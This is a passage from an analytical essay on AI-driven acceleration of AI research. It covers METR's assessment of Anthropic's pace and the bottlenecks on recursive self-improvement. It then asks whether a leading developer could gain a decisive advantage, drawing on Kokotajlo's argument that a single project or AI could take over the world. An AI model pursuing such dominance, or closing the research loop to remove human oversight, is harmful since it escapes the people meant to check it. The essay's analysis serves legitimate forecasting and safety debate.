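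The 2026 evidence is mostly about choosing experiments, which is a different skill from extrapolating their results. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the company's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at AI research decisions 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Better decisions reduce the number of experiments needed, so this is some evidence that labour can replace compute. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still called for more data on whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Limited compute is therefore the most plausible candidate for stopping a software-only acceleration, though a company can keep raising that limit by buying more chips.

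### Data and feedback from the world

Models learned most of what they know from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of such text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human experts can write more examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate anything useful to a system that is better than they are. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Cunningham and colleagues cite one analysis that attributes most algorithmic progress to models learning more from the same data, which would keep data from becoming a bottleneck. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in the data. Some of these improvements, such as filtering out bad text, probably help only once.

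Developers have partly overcome the shortage of human text by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Computers can often check answers in AI research too, so the shortage looks unlikely to stop the feedback loop.

Bad feedback is a harder problem. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, warns that biased or noisy signals can lead an agent to change the wrong part of itself, and that errors can build up over repeated rounds. Models that correct their own answers without an outside check sometimes make them worse. Even when a round produces a better agent, that agent may not be better at making improvements, which is what the loop needs.

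Outside computing, researchers often wait a long time for results, however capable they are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has speculated that better-designed drugs could shorten clinical trials to about a year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. Slow trials would limit what the loop's owner could do with its results, but they would not hold back the loop itself.

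### Tasks that resist automation

Imagine a research project that takes 100 days, of which 10 go to work that only people can do. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, so it runs 5.3 times as fast. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI finishes its share instantly, the 10 human days remain, and the whole runs at most ten times faster. (Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.)

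*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) builds the same idea into a general model, in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. That share can change. If the human part shrinks from 10 days to 1, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 to 100. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with a number, μ (mu), which is the percentage by which the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks for each 1 per cent rise in the level of technology. In the example, if μ is 1, each doubling of the technology halves the human share and doubles the maximum speed-up. If μ is 0.1, a doubling raises the maximum only from 10 to about 10.7.

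Nobody has measured how quickly the human share of the work will shrink, but a 2026 test suggests which tasks might stay with people. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study that gave agents the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but were poor at deciding which hypotheses to consider and what evidence would answer the question, and they did not start again when an approach had clearly failed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but says that models are still less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

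Better models may overcome those weaknesses, so the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan leaves them out of his argument. He expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task that anyone can specify, because people will still do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off.

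The precedent is useful but may not last, since Narayanan is describing companies that still want people in charge. He thinks the human bottleneck is good because it gives people enough chances to oversee the process, and he worries that a fully closed loop would remove those chances. A company racing its competitors might remove them deliberately, and human work would then no longer limit the loop.

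### How many researchers can work at once

The growth equation allows for some duplicated effort, but it still implies that a company with enough researchers could progress as fast as it liked. Trammell (2026) rejects this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In his example, no number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find a possible improvement, make the change, test it, and repeat the process several times. An accurate simulator would let them run many tests at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

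Trammell therefore proposes that useful research effort is limited either by the researchers and equipment available or by the "parallelization technology" needed to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results, whichever is scarcer. If a company's tools can keep at most a million agents usefully busy, running ten million won't get more research done until the tools improve.

Many computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones, which could limit how fast an AI improves itself. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but they don't shorten the chain of steps inside each experiment. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2026) argues that some problems, including certain physical simulations, are sequential by nature, so adding parallel computing can't remove the wait.

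The other reason is that agents have to coordinate, which means avoiding repeated work, learning from one another's results and spreading out over the promising directions. AI has a large advantage here because copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. Trammell thinks the switch from people to AI could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. Copies of one model also tend to think alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and a Bohr.

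What happens next depends on how fast the tools for coordination improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the ceiling never matters, and r > 1 still means acceleration.
- If they improve faster than AI technology as a whole but more slowly than the workforce grows, an explosion still happens, later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

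An r above 1 is therefore not enough to predict an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out in the software loop. Researchers have barely studied how much research speeds up as more agents work on it at once. Trammell suggests giving groups of different sizes the same problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. His ceiling applies only to the gains from adding researchers, so a company could still speed up its research by making each agent more intelligent or by training agents to think differently from one another.

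### Long training runs

If every round of improvement needed a new three-month training run, a company could complete only four rounds a year. Its growth could not become infinite, according to Ord's argument about generation time, but four runs that each made the software ten times better would still improve it 10,000-fold in a year.

Companies can also get around the wait by improving a finished model with shorter rounds of later training, or by using gains in efficiency to shorten the next run instead of building a more capable model. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far these methods can go. A minimum training time limits how often the loop can repeat, but it would stop the acceleration only if the gain from each run also stopped growing.

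### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and expects progress to be very rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, also regards self-improvement as real but doesn't expect it to lead to a fast takeoff.

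Naam's chart of the loop's strength draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate was much closer to the threshold. They estimated that engineers' productivity rises by 9 per cent for each point on the capabilities index, while a self-sustaining loop needs 15 per cent. But they note that total research output rises by less, because labour is only one of the inputs. One estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour therefore counts for a third of research effort, the 9 per cent becomes about 3, a fifth of what the loop needs. The 9 per cent also assumes that engineers had become four times as productive. If they had become only twice as productive, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain would be about 1.5 per cent, a tenth of what the loop needs. So Naam's range is reasonable,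 and he reaches it without assuming that AI progress is about to stall.

His claim that there was no sign of acceleration has held up less well. In November 2026, less than two months after his essay, METR published an assessment that found Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. According to Salvaggio, METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that the doubling understates AI's contribution. AI assistance doesn't directly give Anthropic more chips or data, so research work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace.

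This reply also supports the case for bottlenecks. O'Shei reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate they are twelve times as productive. Suppose half of the earlier progress came from growing compute and continued at the same rate. The other half, from research, would have had to triple for the total to double. But in the growth equation, twelve times as much labour should make research nearly six times as fast even with λ at 0.7, and more than 30 times as fast with λ at 1.40. Either the staff greatly overestimate their gain, or something other than labour is already holding research back.

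The METR result doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's compute was also growing. A better reply to Naam is that the loop is getting stronger. His estimate treats labour as a fixed third of research effort, but that share will grow as AI takes over more of the research, so the estimate will increasingly understate the loop's strength. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Naam says he could be wrong, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and better data is needed.

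Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, is unsure whether an intelligence explosion will happen. He doubts that it matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike either way. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, has since grown more sceptical that debates about AI safety should centre on it. But the speed of improvement does matter for recursive dominance, because a leader that pulls away in months gives its rivals far less time to respond than one that improves steadily until 2040.

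## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Naam and his critics disagree about what is happening inside a few companies, which mostly publish what they choose. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR what METR calls unprecedented access to its internal data. METR used that access to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study behind the claim that Anthropic's pace has doubled.

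### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined training compute, headcount, AI usage and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

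The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on how METR handles the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that alternative analyses range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the lower number, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up since then. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 would presumably be the misleading figure.

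The clearest evidence of acceleration comes from unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. An earlier Anthropic document had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and the newer internal models raised that figure to 1.9.

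Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted that limit when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding bears directly on the previous section's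 question, but readers can't verify it from the published text.

Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it stood to benefit from appearing to make fast progress. It had told investors that same week that AI "may imminently" accelerate its progress enough to meet a threshold in its own safety policy, and it had completed the sale by 20 November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future, which gave it a reason to be cautious. These incentives don't show that the estimate is wrong, but they make the missing evidence more important.

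### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A new method can speed up AI progress without any help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures that seemed to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People still did nearly all the research at that time.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has risen to 1.9 times its old rate, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times without AI. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

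Training compute is only part of what a company buys, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

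If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, the pace of research doubles. The labour alone would multiply the pace by 1.46 and the compute alone by 1.37, so labour accounts for about 55 per cent of the acceleration. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by that share attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

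The argument depends on whether Anthropic increased its research compute faster than before, and an incentive to buy chips is weaker evidence of that than a record of buying them. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) assumes instead that only labour accelerated. On that assumption, METR's finding rules out the strongest version of the compute bottleneck, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips, though the bottleneck could still appear later. Figures for Anthropic's research compute over the past two years would help greatly to settle the question.

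Even if Tadepalli is right, AI may have caused more than 44 per cent of the speed-up in the ordinary sense of "caused", because without AI the company would have had less reason to buy the extra chips. But the speed-up would then have depended on those chips, so it would be a poor guide to what AI could do with a fixed number of chips.

### What METR disputed in Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of automating research with catastrophic results. METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as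 a "no".

Anthropic corrected the presentation, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised no further objection to it. The review still criticized the survey and, more broadly, the argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. By the autumn, METR thought this had probably happened.

The August report led to a dispute over its estimate of how much AI speeds up research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which also read the private version, calculated a speed-up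 of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and the change plausibly comes from AI doing the research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

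These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so a company that sets itself a precise threshold and does its own measuring can usually defend a claim that it is still just below the threshold.

### What the companies count

The companies' own figures mostly describe how they use AI. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The second figure is more informative because it covers whole pieces of work, not just writing code. About three quarters of the work still had closer human involvement.

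Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It warns that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* describes an internal Anthropic test in which each new model has to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody had audited any of these figures, which came out days after Anthropic first filed to go public.

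In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and were contributing code faster and running more experiments. But OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably speed up less than these measures suggest, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

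OpenAI's November figures are more useful because they include the failures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, but OpenAI's intern still needs help with about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day. Its success rate also varies with the kind of work. It is 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

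### Why 80 per cent of the code is not five times the progress

The share of tasks AI does, the amount each researcher gets done, and the pace of AI progress are three different measures. If AI writes 80 per cent of the code, people write only a fifth of it, but that doesn't necessarily mean that each researcher gets five times as much done or that AI progresses five times as fast.

Take a researcher who works 50 hours a week and used to spend 20 of them writing code. The other 30 went on choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. AI now writes 80 per cent of the code, which leaves 4 hours of coding, but the researcher spends another 4 hours checking what the AI wrote. The same week's work takes 38 hours instead of 50, so output per researcher rises by a factor of 1.32. (The 20 hours and the 4 hours of checking are invented for the example.)

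Research on algorithms needs compute for experiments as well as labour. Under Greenblatt's formula, if research compute grows as before, increasing labour to 1.32 times its previous level makes this research only 1.16 times as fast. If half of all progress used to come from larger training runs, and those keep growing at their old rate, overall progress is 1.08 times as fast.

| Starting assumption | Output per researcher | Pace of research on algorithms | Pace of overall progress |
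|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 80% of the code, as above | 1.32 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Researchers really are five times as productive | 5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Overall progress has doubled | 7.4 | 3 | 2 |

So AI could write four fifths of a company's code and speed up its progress by only 8 per cent. The last row works backwards from METR's finding. To double overall progress through labour alone, AI would have to make researchers more than seven times as productive. Cotra uses slightly different assumptions and gets four to nine times. A gain of that size would have been enough when the acceleration began, but faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so Cotra estimates that the gain needed today is perhaps tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally report.

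A claim of a tenfold gain in this sense is extraordinary. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doing everything faster, including thinking and talking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had proposed a similar test for Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain. The test was whether the company would be just as happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. The piece considered a gain that large very unlikely at the time.

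The share of work that the companies report AI doing is too small to explain a gain of seven or ten times. If the 26 per cent of work that Anthropic's AI did with little supervision had stopped taking any human time, researchers would get through about 1.35 times as much. For AI to have caused most of a doubling, it must also have made people several times faster at the work they still do themselves. That is possible, since an agent that finds a bug or prepares an experiment can save days without doing the whole task. But the doubling may also be an overestimate, or research compute may have contributed more to it than METR believes.

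Experiments measure AI's effect on research speed better than surveys do, because people are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

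This was a pilot with a single, easily scored task. It also compared a new model with an older one, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. Still, it measured a difference in output per researcher rather than relying on people's guesses. A larger version that covered the rest of a researcher's job, including choosing what to work on, would be more informative than another survey.

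### Time horizons and useful work

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI can do on its own. METR has people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of five hours means the model has an even chance of completing tasks that would take a human expert five hours, though the model may need only minutes.

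*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve hours, but with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The models were becoming too capable for the test to measure precisely, because it contained few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had only guessed how long a person would take.

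METR revised the test in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on a wider set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

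The gap is wider for work inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, using a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. Extrapolating from capability scores, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. His central estimates for real work are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the benchmark horizon is 133 times as long as the first and 177 times as long as the second.

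The comparison is fair as a warning, but the size of the ratio depends heavily on the 80 per cent standard. OpenAI's success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, from 46 per cent at two to four hours to 35 per cent at four to eight. If even short tasks often fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as vague instructions or missing access, the 80 per cent horizon will be tiny however capable the model is. At 50 per cent, the horizon inside OpenAI would presumably be around two hours, which is still well short of the benchmarks, but by far less than a hundredfold. Naam also considers the objections that some of the tasks at work may be impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he has data for.

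Benchmarks overstate how capable models are because automatic scoring requires tasks with a clear right answer, which are also the easiest to train on. Progress is therefore likely to be fastest where it is easiest to measure. Chan and colleagues note that models with high scores may not make people more productive in practice, and that GPT-6, one of OpenAI's strongest models, still fails some research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

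AECI has the same weakness, and Bot Mutiny reports that models are now close to the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. Anthropic may have doubled its pace on well-specified tasks but gained much less in choosing which research to pursue. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might.

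## Whether a small lead over rivals grows or shrinks

If Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before, its lead over any rival that hasn't sped up will grow. If its rivals have sped up too, the effect is harder to work out, because a lead can be measured in months or in capability, and faster progress can change one without changing the other.

Suppose a follower stays six months behind the leader. If both companies come to progress ten times as fast as today, those six months will cover what would now take five years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. At that pace, a follower with algorithms six months out of date needs about 1.7 times as much compute as the leader to get the same result. At ten times the pace, it would need 243 times as much. A rich rival could buy enough chips to make up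 for the first difference, but not the second.

The example assumes that the follower stays exactly six months behind, and most of the disagreement is about whether it would.

### Kokotajlo's argument from military history

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain such an advantage even if AI improves gradually. People who expect gradual improvement often conclude that nobody will, because many projects will share in the progress, technology will spread through trade and theft, and coalitions will balance whoever is ahead. Kokotajlo started from a slogan of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that in such a future there was still at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project, or a single AI, would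 be able to take over the world if it chose to.

Kokotajlo concluded that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players and on which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90 per cent of the time. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and in a dogfight against planes 30 years older, only a shortage of ammunition would limit the newer ones. No state ever had a 30-year lead over its actual rivals. But if technology moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years should be worth as much as 30 years were then.

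He argued that one project could get that far ahead without doing more research than the rest of the world combined. In his model, each project chooses whether to publish its discoveries or keep them secret, and it can use its own secrets plus everything public. Suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, the leader has 100 secret ones and each of nine rivals has 50. The rivals have 450 secrets between them, but each can use only 1,050 innovations, while the leader can use 1,100. The leader also adds to its secrets slightly faster, so the gap grows. It grows faster still if having more innovations speeds up research, as it would with self-improving AI.

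Keeping a lead also depends on keeping the technology secret. Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to become 10 or 100 times faster along with research, because they would still depend on people in companies and governments much like today's. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to make its first bomb. The leader also wouldn't have to expose its technology by selling it, since investors or a government could fund it for years. England tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo thought that an entire economy leaks far more than an AI project does.

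He also considered whether the other projects could unite against the leader and deny it their shared technology. He expected this to be harder than organising a trade embargo, since he thought AI progress depends much more on a few unusually able people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself count as a project that could gain a decisive advantage. This is a very broad use of the word "project", as he partly admitted, although he thought only a few people would control even a broad coalition's AI.

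His own scenario overstates how much a six-month lead is worth. He imagined leading companies becoming secretive about their work and a one-year lead narrowing to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months equal 5 to 50 years. They reach his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

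### The mistake he found

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed a more serious error, which he explains in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He first restates the argument more carefully, as three claims. The first is that the lead a project needs, measured in years, shrinks as progress speeds up. The second is that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common in technology today. The third is that a project has a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for the few years that matter. Kokotajlo still accepted the first two, but he had reached the third by confusing a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time.

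He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. The same is true of projects that keep all their ideas private, and of the two companies in the six-month example. Now suppose the leading project produces only 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90 per cent from public research. The public research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader gains a little distance, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

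A hypothetical example shows how much this weakens the argument. Suppose the leader is 90 ideas ahead and the follower gains access to 30 new ideas a year, which makes the lead three years. If public research becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains access to 300 ideas a year and catches up on those 90 in less than four months. The lead required for world domination also falls, from 30 years to 3, so the leader still has only about a tenth of the lead it needs. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

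A leader might still keep its lead from shrinking. Its secrets help only itself, its reputation attracts staff and investors, it can lobby for rules that hold competitors back, and more users may bring it more data. These advantages would have to outweigh lost sales, spying and employees defecting to rivals, as well as the lead's automatic shrinkage. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage.

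Readers of the review raised two doubts about the correction. One asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. In that case even the example of the identical cars is worrying, because the distance between them keeps growing. Another reader suggested that spying and leaking are social activities that won't speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but couldn't say whether it would be enough to keep the lead from shrinking. Whether the lead shrinks therefore depends in practice on how much of a follower's progress comes from other people's work.

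### How followers catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might compete with them. The ratio is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Such a company probably can't invent new methods faster than the leaders, who can run more experiments and pay higher salaries, but it can copy the methods they develop.

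Rivals can sometimes copy an advance quickly. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute. Once one company has shown that a method works, the others know where to put their effort. But they still have to train a model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps making progress while they do. The leader can also copy its followers, especially if they publish their work.

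A follower can also train its own model on the leader's model's answers to a large number of questions, which developers loosely call distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, though the evidence is patchy and the benefit depends on the skill. One small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 92.8 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3 per cent. On a harder science test it scored only 49.1 per cent, while R1 scored 71.5 per cent. To get strong reasoning in many settings, a follower also has to train its model by trial and error. Epoch AI concludes that all these methods together probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. It adds that the gap could widen even if the ratio of compute stays the same, because the leaders can run more AI researchers.

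Copying also helps less as the follower gets closer. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, represents a follower's speed as

a + δG

where a is the progress from its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. As G shrinks, so does the second term. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader at first, yet needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely. If it drew level, its own research would run at only about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. The leader could stay ahead indefinitely by giving less than 1 per cent of its compute to improving its models. Gan took the six and twelve months from a scenario and worked out the other figures from them, so none of them is a measurement. But they show how a follower could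 stay close for years and still have little chance of overtaking.

Parker Whitfill has described a way a follower might overtake the leader. Suppose the leader's first model builds a second, which builds a third. Once the leader sells access to the third model, a follower can use it to work on a fourth without having paid for the research behind the earlier ones. The released model supplies research labour as well as ideas to copy, so the follower's own research (the a in Gan's equation) speeds up too. This is a real advantage, but the follower still needs chips for experiments and training. The leader has also had the third model for longer and has presumably been using it for the same purpose.

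### Models that stay inside the company

The leader could decline to sell the third model. It could use its best system internally and sell a weaker or narrower one, or limit how much outsiders can use it. It could also forbid customers to use the model to build competitors, though it is unclear how the leader would enforce the ban. OpenAI already hides the full chain of thought of its reasoning models to stop rivals from training on it.

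Companies have models that outsiders can't use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A delay in release matters more as progress speeds up. If a company waits four months before selling each new model, its followers now work with tools that are four months out of date. If progress were ten times faster, the same wait would put those tools behind by more than three years of progress at today's pace.

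Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to agree to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies whose internal progress becomes visible to rivals, and profitable, only after a delay. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before anyone responds and makes breaking an agreement more tempting.

However, holding models back costs money. The leader Kokotajlo describes could fund itself with investors' money for years, but frontier developers now rely on sales to help pay for their chips. A company that sold only inferior models would risk losing those sales to competitors, along with part of the funding for its next model. It might accept the loss if chips were scarce enough that its own AI researchers could make better use of them than its customers could. Even then, a thief could erase much of its lead in a day by copying the model file.

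### How far apart the developers are now

The leading American AI companies are very close together. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, gave a fictional company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. Its authors graded the scenario in 2026 and estimated that the real lead among the top American companies was zero to two months. A reader objected that no company leads overall, because different companies are ahead in different areas.

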